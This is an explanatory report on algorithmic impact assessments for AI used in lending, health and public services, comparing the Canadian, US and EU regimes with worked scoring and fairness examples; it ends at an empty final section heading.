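# Impact Assessments for AI Systems in Health, Lending and Public Services

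## What an impact assessment is and what explaining a model can mean

An impact assessment is a structured, written study of the effects that a project or system is likely to have. Whoever is responsible for the project usually carries it out before work starts. Governments first required such studies for projects such as pipelines and gas wells, then for databases of personal information. Since about 2018, researchers and lawmakers have extended the idea to software that makes or supports decisions about people, under the name algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). Regulators who require an AIA often also require someone to explain how the software reaches its outputs.

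If a bank buys a scoring model to decide on personal loans and refuses a woman's application, she may want to know why. A good answer will be about her debts, her payment history, or perhaps a mistake in her file. A regulator looking at the same refusal has reason to ask who else the model turns away, which nobody can tell from her file. A bank can satisfy either request and completely fail the other, though people tend to call both "transparency".

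### From gas wells to software

These studies descend from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which made US federal agencies examine a project's environmental consequences before approving it. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 comparison of assessment regimes by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes a typical case. In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill dozens of coalbed methane wells across 1,840 acres of Wyoming, on land leased from the federal government. It hired consultants, who sent fieldworkers to record the condition of the air, soil and water, the vulnerable species and the historic remains. The consultants then compared the drilling plan with a smaller plan and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which had to grant or refuse the permit, published the study and took public comments before deciding.

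That comparison with no drilling matters because an impact in this sense is always a difference between two forecasts. The bureau matters too, because it was the forum Anadarko faced. Data & Society, following the sociologist Mark Bovens, uses "forum" for a body that can question the responsible party, pass judgement and impose consequences.

Privacy assessments kept the study that earlier impact assessments required but lost much of the outside scrutiny. US federal agencies write a privacy impact assessment when they launch or change a system that handles personal information, and each agency judges its own work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a similar study when the handling of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, but companies decide whether to publish it.

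Early proposals for algorithmic impact assessments had a fairly modest aim. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of them, including one by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst on the use of big data in policing. Selbst noticed that government agencies were buying software without understanding what it did, and saw an assessment largely as a way to make somebody describe it. The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal would have required public agencies to assess the systems they bought, which would force vendors to open those systems to scrutiny. A 2019 bill in the US Congress, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have extended the duty to large private companies but let them decide whether to publish their assessments. The 2022 version added public summaries, but Congress passed neither bill. Canada's scored questionnaire for federal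 decision systems and the European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment did become part of binding rules.

### Who knows what

Anadarko could at least describe its own wells, but knowledge of a software system is often split between two organisations. The developer builds the system or puts it on the market (EU law uses the word "provider"). The deployer uses it in its own work. Here the deployer is the bank, and elsewhere it may be a hospital or a city.

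The developer of the loan model knows what data went into it, which variables it uses and how often it erred in testing, but may not know where the bank sets the cutoff, who applies at the bank's branches, or whether loan officers ever overrule a score. The bank knows these things but may know very little about how the model works. If a law puts the whole duty on the developer, the assessment will contain a sound technical description and guesswork about the setting. If the duty falls entirely on the deployer, the setting will be described well and the model will be guesswork, unless the law also makes the developer hand over its documents.

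Lawmakers have proposed different ways to divide responsibility for assessments between developers and users. *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) compares several bills on this and other points. California's Assembly Bill 13, which stalled in the state senate in 2021, would have required firms bidding to supply decision software to a state agency to report on the software's capabilities, limits, tests and possible discriminatory effects. The 2022 federal bill covered both companies that develop such systems and companies that use them.

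Even a perfect split between the two may not be enough. Metcalf and colleagues argue that no single party, whether a regulator, an affected community or an independent auditor, has enough insight to judge a system's effects. Auditors, for example, often have to test a system from the outside because intellectual property law keeps them from seeing the design documents.

### Three grades of explanation

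"Explain the model" is an ambiguous instruction, and a bank could reasonably respond to it in three quite different ways.

It could supply **system documentation**, which describes the whole system's purpose, data, performance and limits. Developers already have formats for this. A model card accompanies a model and records how they built and tested it, and a datasheet does the same for the data. The refused applicant would learn from these that the model estimates the chance of missed payments, which years of lending data it was trained on, and perhaps that it performs poorly for people with short credit histories. This helps a bank decide whether to buy the system, and it is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't explain her refusal, since the document would be the same if the bank had approved her.

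A **decision explanation** gives the person the reasons for her own outcome. An invented scorecard shows what that involves. Every applicant starts with 500 points, gains 1 for each month of credit history, loses 2 for each percentage point of her card limit in use above 30 percent, and loses 40 for each recent missed payment. The bank approves at 520. This applicant has 50 months of history, uses 60 percent of her limit and has missed nothing:

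500 + 50 − 2 × (60 − 30) = 490

She is 30 points short because of her card balance. The bank can also give her a counterfactual explanation, a description of what would have had to be different in her data to change the outcome. If her balance had been 45 percent of her limit, she would have lost 30 points instead of 60 and reached exactly the 520 she needed.

A **mechanistic explanation** is an account of the internal computation that produced the output. For the scorecard, the sum above is the complete explanation. A neural network with millions of learned weights also does arithmetic, and anyone with the file can print every step, but no person can follow a list of several million multiplications. A mechanistic explanation of the network would have to identify which parts respond to unstable income, for example, and how they lowered the applicant's score. She probably wouldn't ask for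 this, but an investigator might want it very much if they suspected that the network was reconstructing ethnicity from postcodes and shopping habits.

A bank with an opaque model can still give her reasons. It runs a separate method on the model afterwards to estimate how much each input mattered. This post-hoc explanation looks just like the reasons from the scorecard, which are the actual calculation, but it only estimates the model's calculation and can be wrong.

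The regulator can't learn from any of the three who else the model turns away. Documentation comes closest, if the developer happened to break down the test results by group. Metcalf and colleagues class both error rates and interpretability measurements as facts about a system's internal performance. They consider such facts essential to an assessment but think it should not end with them.

### Who else is affected

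Some harm is individual. If the applicant's file contains a stranger's missed payment, she wrongly loses 40 points, and correcting the file repairs the damage. A model can also harm a group when every file is correct, by refusing people of one sex or ethnicity far more often than others. Some harm affects a community in ways that no list of mistaken decisions would capture.

Facial recognition is Data & Society's example of that last kind. Its errors can lead police to arrest the wrong person or lock tenants out of their own building. Even when it works as intended, it can discourage people from assembling, and authorities often point it at minority neighbourhoods with a long history of surveillance. Better accuracy doesn't help those residents and may harm them further. Many of them never used the system, and Oduro and colleagues note that developers will need entirely new practices to study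 its effects on them.

Group harm is the kind that assessors measure most, partly because US discrimination law gave them a concept for it. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule does disproportionate harm to a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the rate of the most favoured group. Suppose the bank approves 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another:

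0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

The bank falls below the customary threshold of 0.8. It would have needed 48 approvals in the first group to meet it. The threshold comes from hiring, not lending. It is the "four-fifths rule" in the employee selection guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

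The 0.67 ratio doesn't account for sample size. If the bank had approved 4 of 10 applicants in one group and 6 of 10 in the other, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be about 0.9 standard errors, which often happens by chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap would be about 2.8 standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. A bank that approves 90 percent of one group and 98 percent of another has an approval ratio of 0.92, which looks close to equal, but it refuses the first group five times as often. The ratio also doesn't show whether the groups differed in their ability to repay, whether an equally accurate model would have narrowed the gap, how refusals affected applicants, or who never applied.

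Courts have traditionally considered some of these matters separately, after the number has been calculated. Under the employment statute, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that its practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the person suing can respond with a less discriminatory alternative. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) complain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that AI researchers took the four-fifths rule from the law, renamed it the "disparate impact metric" and built it into popular fairness software without the rest of the law. Oduro and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the rule succeeded because it suits machine learning tools and is fairly easy to satisfy by statistical means, even though it has no clear empirical grounding.

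Its legal footing in the United States is now weak as well. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the hiring guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. According to the Justice Department's summary of the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the statute, has proposed rescinding the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The statute still stands, and experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, advised employers to keep running the analysis. The 0.8 threshold also remains in the software toolkits, regardless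 of what happens to the guidelines.

The ratio has a more basic limit that better statistics won't remove. Somebody must first decide what the groups are and record who belongs to them, so the ratio can't be computed for a group that nobody has recognised. Oduro and colleagues point out that many European data practices forbid collecting ethnicity at all. The United States, Europe and Brazil also understand race in ways that may not be compatible.

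### Impacts as stand-ins for harms

The adverse impact ratio is an example of what Metcalf and colleagues call an "impact". Their central claim is that impacts are measurable substitutes for harms, not the harms themselves. An impact exists because the people who set up an assessment agreed to measure it and hold someone responsible for it. In a hiring example from Data & Society, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that a woman unfairly doesn't get the job. Similarly, environmental studies measure pollutants in a river, while the people downstream get ill, lose crops and can no longer swim there.

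An agency can't compare two plans without measuring something, so it has to use measurable substitutes for harm. This becomes a problem when a substitute no longer reflects the harm but everyone keeps managing the substitute. Metcalf and colleagues give two cases.

In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its role in Myanmar from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. The consultants followed the standard framework and reported impacts on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, they listed that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incite violence. They did not mention the flight of some 650,000 Rohingya refugees to Bangladesh, which was the reason for the study.

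The other case is a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. These outcomes are reactions to a family by neighbours and agencies rather than abuse itself, so, as the writer Virginia Eubanks argued, the model predicts what an unfair system would do next. An assessor who checked its predictions against the same records could find it highly accurate even if it was poor at identifying abuse.

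Who picks the substitute therefore matters a great deal. A company that assesses itself and answers to nobody outside will in time decide what counts as an impact, and will probably choose what it already measures. Metcalf and colleagues borrow the term "legal endogeneity" for this, meaning that organisations end up writing the content of the law that governs them. They also describe an "assessor's regress", in which it takes an assessment to find out whether a system does harm, and apparently another to find out whether the first caught every harm. Their solution is a legitimate forum with the power to demand changes, where technical experts, social scientists and the people affected agree on what an adequate study must cover.

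Metcalf and colleagues describe the problem more convincingly than they solve it. They argue that a regulator cannot simply decree the list of impacts, because it lacks the field research and the contacts in affected communities. That may well be true, but a bank has to know what to submit, and a court needs something to check the submission against. Data & Society identifies ten components that every assessment regime has to settle, including who conducts the study, whether the public can read it and what redress follows, but deliberately does not recommend how to arrange them. Algorithmic harms make the job harder. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) observe that these harms are often spread thinly over a large population, or arise from several separately managed systems stacked on top of each other. They also concede that evidence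 was lacking on whether algorithmic impact assessments would be an effective, or even desirable, form of governance.

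## Canada's scored questionnaire for federal decision systems

Canada's federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they let software make or support decisions about people. The rule comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments built or bought after April 2020. A department answers a long questionnaire, and many of the answers earn points. The total places the system in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact), and higher levels have stricter requirements.

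The directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that assists or replaces human judgement, so a list of if/then rules counts as well as a neural network. It applies even when an official makes the final decision, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat is the central office that maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. The directive covers only decisions about "clients", meaning those a department serves or regulates, and it excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes.

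### How the score works

As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage the risks. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
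| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Suppose a benefits system collects 98 risk points:

98 / 169 = 58 percent

Level III runs from 51 to 75 percent, so this is a high-impact system. But if the department also earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which means 62 of the 77, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score:

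98 − 0.15 × 98 = 83.3

83.3 / 169 = 49 percent

That is Level II, which runs from 26 to 50 percent. The system still makes the same decisions about the same people.

A department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the 15 percent deduction, which is worth 14.7 risk points in this example. With 61 points it gets no deduction. Points above 62 don't increase the deduction, so the score creates no incentive to do more. A department can also reach 62 without consulting anyone, because the other measures are worth 67 points, or 87 percent of the total.

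Mitigation has the largest effect near the top of the scale. A raw score between 51 and about 58 percent falls from Level III to Level II, while one between 76 and about 88 percent falls from Level IV to Level III. With good mitigation, a system needs roughly 150 of the 169 risk points to count as very high impact.

Rewarding mitigation has some merit. A department that keeps a full record of its decisions and offers a workable appeal will probably catch more of its mistakes, and the prospect of a lower level gives it a practical reason to build these things early. But the levels are supposed to measure impact, and a refused work permit harms the applicant just as much when the department has logged the refusal properly. The Secretariat seems to accept this for the measures that the directive imposes once the level is known, since only measures that the department reports in the questionnaire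 can change the level.

Some of those measures are mandatory anyway. A department must state whether it has a process for testing its data for bias and whether people can challenge a decision, and the directive requires both.

The instruction for missing information is harder to defend. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that missing information makes the system look safer. If the team behind the 98-point system could not answer risk questions worth 14 points, the score would be 84, just under 50 percent, and the system would fall to Level II without any mitigation. This is especially likely to happen when a department buys its software from a vendor that shares little information. A few questions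 offer "Unsure" and then require a reason. Offering it on every question, and scoring it like the riskiest answer, would fix the problem.

### Questions about explanation and affected groups

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions. Two of the algorithm questions bear directly on explanation. The department has to state whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and whether its process will be difficult to interpret or explain. All the algorithm questions together are worth 9 percent of the risk score, while each level spans about 25 percent, so these two answers can change the level only if the system is already near a boundary.

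Two of the mitigation questions also concern explanation. The first is whether the audit trail, the system's running record of what it did, captures information that would help explain a decision. The second is whether the system can produce reasons when someone needs them. A department using a neural network with a post-hoc explanation method could answer yes to the second question, even after admitting earlier in the questionnaire that the process is hard to interpret. The department does not have to say whether the reasons match the model's actual calculation.

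The questions about groups are more probing. A department must say whether it serves "equity denied groups" and whether it has tested the system's performance for people of different ages, races, languages and so on, and for people with various disabilities. If it found differences, it must say whether they are justified and whether it has dealt with their consequences. It must also say whether some groups of clients will suffer the most from the system, and explain its answer even if it is no. Another question is whether variables in the model could be proxies for protected characteristics, as a postcode can be for ethnicity.

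The Secretariat's description of the levels refers to the rights, health and economic interests of "individuals or communities", but the corresponding questions in the questionnaire cover only individuals. A department rates the likely effect on individuals' rights, their dignity and privacy, their health and their economic interests. It gives no equivalent rating for a neighbourhood or an ethnic community. The only other thing it rates on the same scale is the natural environment.

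The consultation questions do mention communities. The department must say whether it will consult the clients the system affects most, and whether it will consult "clients or communities" that the system will harm. If it won't, it must explain why. It also reports whether anyone it consulted raised concerns about matters such as surveillance or human rights, and how it dealt with them. Publishing a "no" with a weak explanation would embarrass the department. But consultation is worth at most 10 points, and refusing to consult doesn't raise the risk score.

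### What each level requires

An appendix to the directive sets out the requirements for each level. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and a later draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), agree on the main points:

| Level | Explanation | Peer review | Human involvement |
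|---|---|---|---|
| I | A general explanation, published online | None | The system may decide alone |
| II | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | At least one expert | The system may decide alone |
| III | As for Level II | At least one expert | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | As for Level II | At least two experts | A human makes the final decision |

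If the 98-point system is at Level III, a human has to make the final decision on every case, but at Level II the software can decide alone. The explanation and the number of reviewers stay the same, so the department's 62 mitigation points mainly allow it to remove the human decision-maker. A borderline system seems like one that should keep a human in that role. The 2024 draft slightly narrowed the difference between the levels by having humans at Levels I and II take part in quality assurance, with the power to override the system.

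The explanation required at Level I is a form of system documentation, which under the draft covers the system's role, its input data, the criteria it applies, any audit results and the main factors behind its decisions. From Level II upwards, anyone refused a benefit or service also gets an explanation of the decision. Under the draft, this gives the principal factors that led to the output, such as the weights in a scoring system, and describes how officials used that output. Even Level IV does not require a mechanistic explanation. A department with a points-based system could meet the standard by printing the calculation. With a neural network, it would need another way to identify the principal factors, and the appendix has no test for whether it identified them correctly.

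A Level III system also needs approval before launch from the deputy head, the senior civil servant who runs the department. A Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Only Level IV requires a department to persuade an outside body that can refuse approval, the sort of forum that Data & Society considers central to accountability. The mitigation deduction can turn a raw score of 88 percent into Level III, so a department can avoid that forum through its own answers about mitigation.

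The directive has a useful rule for purchased software. If the licence is proprietary, the government must keep the right to access and test the system, including every released version of its components, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and the right to let outsiders do the testing. In principle, this removes the intellectual property obstacle that Metcalf and colleagues described. But the right does not extend to the person whom the system refused, and it depends on the contract terms the department's lawyers secured. In its 2026 instructions, the Secretariat still tells departments to check whether trade secrets could restrict testing. The 2024 draft would also have departments obtain and keep all released versions of the software, which is much easier with a program on a government server than with a model that a vendor runs on its own server.

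### Who checks the answers

Departments assess themselves, so the peer reviewer is an important check on their answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends a reviewer with at least five years of relevant experience, or an acceptable mix of education and experience, who might have one to three months for the work. The reviewer should first compare the questionnaire's answers with the department's documents and confirm the impact level. If the documents don't support the answers, the reviewer should stop until the department has addressed the problem, because every later requirement depends on the level. The reviewer then examines the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and the plans for managing risk. The guide suggests that departments supply the source code, performance figures and evidence of bias testing,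 and give access to the model where possible.

A thorough peer reviewer could catch a score that was low because nobody knew the answers. But Level I systems get no peer review, so if a department's wrong or missing answers put a system at Level I, the system also skips the check most likely to reveal the problem.

The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the review. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Still, the department can publish a summary instead of the full review and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. The guide recommends including people from affected groups but does not require it.

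The officials in charge think the assessments have improved. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports what Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who worked on the questionnaire at the Secretariat, told the World Privacy Forum, a research group, in March 2024. Early assessments often came from IT departments, and Deshaies suggested that their staff may have lacked the background to judge legal questions or effects on human rights. Quality improved when lawyers and specialists in the relevant service took part, and Hall gave the immigration department as an example. Departments don't have to work with the Secretariat's team, but Deshaies said the assessments tend to be more robust when they do. The team holds monthly online meetings to answer questions and comment on drafts.

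The questionnaire also changed in 2023, when it gained questions on the reasons for automating and on the effects on people with disabilities, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. That year the government also added a requirement for Gender-based Analysis Plus, a Canadian method for studying how a policy affects people according to their sex, age, ethnicity, income and other characteristics. All this is plausible and fits with the longer questionnaire, but Deshaies and Hall were judging a process they ran, and Kaye's article has no measure of quality for comparing early assessments with later ones.

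The Secretariat also proposed more formal reporting during the directive's fourth review. Its *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a signed compliance report for each system and a yearly public summary. The 2024 draft requires a senior official to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and to send it to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gave late spring 2025 as the planned date for the revised directive, and the 2026 instructions for the questionnaire cite the new reporting clause. The Secretariat should therefore at least know which systems are about to start, though a department's own summary is weak evidence that a system is fair.

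### An assessment from the immigration department

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada produced nearly half of the 22 assessments that Kaye counted in 2024. One of them covers the International Experience Canada work permit eligibility model, a tool that sorts applications young foreigners submit under an international youth programme.

Under the present questionnaire, the department would place such a tool in the category "access and mobility", because it makes or supports immigration decisions. If the tool only helps officers decide, the department reports partial automation. The tool handles personal information, which raises the data score. The department must also rate how long the effects of a decision could last and how easily someone could reverse them. A young applicant wrongly refused a permit might lose a year or a job offer, and the programme's age limit could turn a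 delay into a permanent refusal. Finally, the department must state what share of applicants the tool will process and whether anyone could suffer from being left out. The question about being left out suits a sorting tool well, because speeding up some applications may make others wait longer.

Unusually, the department attached its Gender-based Analysis Plus report on the tool to this assessment. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, called the move "unheard of in terms of public disclosure". He and other lawyers had asked for such reports before, with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

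This information helps a lawyer representing a refused applicant decide which parts of the file to examine and which objections to raise. Country of origin is closely tied to national or ethnic origin, on which Canadian human rights law forbids discrimination. Travel history could easily act as a proxy for country of origin, since people with some passports can travel much more freely than others. The questionnaire requires the department to address both points but does not ensure that its answers are good. Tao remained critical of the assessment process in general, but according to Kaye, the assessments are the main public source of information about these systems for Tao's clients.

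The example also shows how much depends on voluntary disclosure. The lawyers learned the most useful facts from a supporting document that the department had withheld in other cases. They would have learned almost nothing from a score and a level about why a client's application ended up in a particular pile.

### What the public can see

Departments have to publish the final assessment before they start using a system. There were only 18 published assessments in April 2024, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, and Kaye found 22 a few months later.

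In November 2025 the government released a much larger collection, a register of 409 AI systems at 42 federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry. They counted who uses the systems, who built them and what data they draw on. They also coded the written descriptions to see what departments reported about the algorithm, the procedures around it and the judgement that staff exercise. One author did the first round of coding and all four settled disagreements, but they did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations.

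Employees are the main users of 86 percent of the systems in the register. About 39 percent of the systems were in use and 44 percent were in development. About 21 percent use personal information, and the register does not specify what data another 24 percent use. Departments built 43 percent of the systems themselves and got 38 percent from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft.

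Comparing 22 assessments with 409 systems doesn't show that departments are ignoring the directive. The register came out more than a year after Kaye's count. It also includes many systems that make no decision about anyone, such as chatbots for staff and programs that transcribe meetings, and the directive exempts systems that are still in testing.

The 86 percent figure doesn't prove that departments are complying, either. A system can be internal, in that only officials log in to it, and still greatly affect the public. The register includes a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who assess employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers, and another that helps with security screening at the border. Both support officials' judgements about people or businesses outside the government, which is the kind of use the directive was written for. To measure compliance, someone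 would have to decide which systems in use support an administrative decision and look for an assessment of each. The register doesn't help much with this, since the fields Das and colleagues list do not include an impact level.

Das and colleagues mainly criticise what departments left out of the register. Few entries describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many do not mention possible errors, even for tasks such as classifying documents, where some errors are certain. For example, the entry for a system that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers emphasises its ability to verify them when "certain criteria are met" but gives little idea of what happens to a blurred photograph or an unusual document. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes AI look like reliable office equipment and gives people little basis for contesting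 a decision.

That criticism describes the register fairly but is a little hard on the government, which compiled it from existing material, including published impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. The government presented it as an early version for gathering feedback, as the OECD notes. An inventory can be useful just by showing that a system exists, while details of risks, training and appeals belong in the assessment. But there is no reliable link between the two, so a person who finds a system in the register cannot always see whether it needed an assessment, what level it received, or where to read the answers.

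### The United States without a score

The US government also asks its agencies for impact assessments but does not score them with points. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires a written assessment for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. The assessment has to cover the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not take part in building the system must review it, and an official has to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to put this and the memorandum's other safeguards in place. After that, they were supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted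 a waiver.

The American memorandum has no score, so an agency can't lower a system's level by collecting mitigation points. But the agency must decide whether the system is high-impact, and it has more discretion in that decision than a Canadian department. The Canadian directive covers software that only assists an official, whereas an American agency could argue that the same software is one of several considerations and not a principal basis for the decision. Outsiders would find that argument difficult to check because the memorandum also lets agencies keep their assessments unpublished.

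## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the sale and use of AI systems, binds private companies as well as government bodies, unlike the Canadian and American rules, which bind only government bodies. Article 27 of the Act requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they start using a high-risk AI system. The assessment examines how the system could affect people's rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court. The legal category "high-risk" covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which range from school admissions to border control.

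Scoring people's creditworthiness is on that list. Suppose a software company develops a scoring model and sells it to a bank, which expects to use it on 40,000 personal loan applications a year. The company has to write two documents, and the bank bases part of its FRIA on the second. No bank has had to do this yet, because the EU postponed the duty in July 2026, six days before it was due to start. The same amendment changed some details of the duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together.

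### What the developer writes

The longer document is the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The company must finish it before the model goes on sale. Its main readers are regulators, who use it to judge whether the model complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the contents. For the credit model, the company would describe the loan records it used for training, where they came from and how it cleaned them. It would also explain what the model optimises, the main design choices and any trade-offs. It would report accuracy, both overall and for particular groups, and include signed and dated reports of its tests, which must cover "potentially discriminatory impacts". Small companies may fill in a simpler form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms.

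Annex IV comes closest to covering the model's inner workings where it requires a description of the system's "general logic" and "the relevance of the different parameters". This is again easy to provide for a simple scorecard, but the second phrase is awkward for a neural network, since engineers usually use "parameters" for the millions of learned weights. The company would probably take the phrase to mean the input variables and rank income, debts and payment history by their average influence on the score. The resulting system documentation would include a post-hoc explanation, but the annex does not require a mechanistic one.

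The shorter document, the instructions for use, goes to the bank. Article 13 requires a design transparent enough for the bank to interpret the model's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the model's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could endanger people's rights, and the arrangements for human oversight. The company has to report results for specific groups only "when appropriate", and to describe how the model's output can be explained only "where applicable". If the model produces only a probability, the company could therefore write that the model has no explanation function. Whether the bank can still interpret the output well enough is a matter of judgement.

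The company makes that judgement first, because under Article 43 developers check their own compliance, without an outside inspector, for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics. The regulator can later get full access to the documentation and to the training and test data under Article 74, but it can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other checks. A neural network's source code may not help much, because what the model learned from the loan records is in its weights. Article 74 does not mention weights, though the regulator's general powers over products may cover them. For biometric systems, an outside inspector can examine the trained model and its parameters as a last resort.

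### The bank's six answers

Article 27(1) divides the FRIA into six elements, labelled (a) to (f). The answers below are invented, but a bank could plausibly give them.

Element (a) describes the process in which the bank will use the model. People apply online, and the model estimates the probability that each will miss payments. The bank approves anyone below 4 percent, refuses anyone above 10 percent and sends the rest to a loan officer. These cutoffs largely determine who gets a loan, but they are missing from the technical documentation because the developer does not know them.

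Element (b) is how long and how often the bank will use the model. If the model scores every application over a three-year licence, it will score 120,000. At that volume, even a small error rate means many wrong refusals.

For element (c), the bank identifies the categories of people and groups that its use of the model is likely to affect. It should start with applicants and pick out those who tend to have short credit histories, such as young adults, recent immigrants and people who divorced after years of having credit in a spouse's name. A refusal may also hurt an applicant's partner and children, who do not appear in the data. The word "groups" can be read to include communities. A bank that is the main lender in a poor district could therefore assess how a rise in refusals would affect the district, but Article 27 does not specifically require this.

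Element (d) is the hardest. The bank must set out the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the developer's instructions. Suppose the instructions show that, with a cutoff of 10 percent, the model wrongly refuses 5 percent of reliable borrowers with long credit histories and 15 percent of reliable borrowers with short ones. The bank expects 4,000 applications a year from reliable people with short histories:

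0.15 × 4,000 = 600

0.05 × 4,000 = 200

The model will wrongly refuse about 600 of them a year, 400 more than if it were as accurate for them as for everyone else. The bank can calculate this only because the developer thought it "appropriate" to report results by length of credit history. Otherwise the bank would have to run its own tests or guess.

Article 9 requires the developer to analyse only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the model's design or by supplying technical information, so some of this risk is left to the bank alone. For example, a bank that lowers its refusal cutoff from 10 to 7 percent will turn away more borrowers who would have repaid, and the developer can do little about it.

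The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the bank should estimate both, but Article 27 gives it no scale for either. The bank also has to connect the harm to a right, and the Charter contains no right to a loan. If the 600 people are disproportionately immigrants, the relevant right is non-discrimination. If someone loses their home because of a refusal, the bank could cite the right to private and family life. A bank with no experience of rights law might easily record the harm as "inaccurate scores" without identifying the right affected.

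To investigate ethnic discrimination, the bank needs data that European organisations often avoid collecting, as Oduro and colleagues pointed out. The amendment helps a little by adding Article 4a, which lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers already had a similar permission. The bank must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. But the article creates no duty to look for bias, and a bank that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has no data to process.

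For element (e), the bank describes how it will carry out human oversight according to the developer's instructions. It might write that trained loan officers review every application the model scores between 4 and 10 percent and may overrule the model. The bank does not have to report how often they overrule it, though that would be better evidence that the oversight works.

Someone at the bank who reads (a), (d) and (e) together should notice that no officer will look at any of the 600 reliable borrowers, because officers see only the middle band and the model put those borrowers above 10 percent. This is a good argument for making the bank write the assessment, since the developer could not have found the flaw without the cutoffs, and the bank might have missed it if it hadn't written down the error rates next to the procedure.

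Element (f) covers the measures the bank will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain. The bank could offer every refused applicant a human review and name an executive who can switch the model off. The wording concerns what happens after harm occurs. Sending applicants with short histories to an officer from the start would be an obvious improvement, but Article 27 does not require this.

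Unlike Anadarko's consultants, the bank does not have to compare its plan with an alternative, such as a simpler scorecard or its existing loan officers. The six elements also set no level of risk at which the bank must give up the model. EU data protection law is stricter on this point, because an organisation whose data protection assessment still shows a high risk after safeguards must consult the data protection authority before it goes ahead.

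### Who must do it and who reads it

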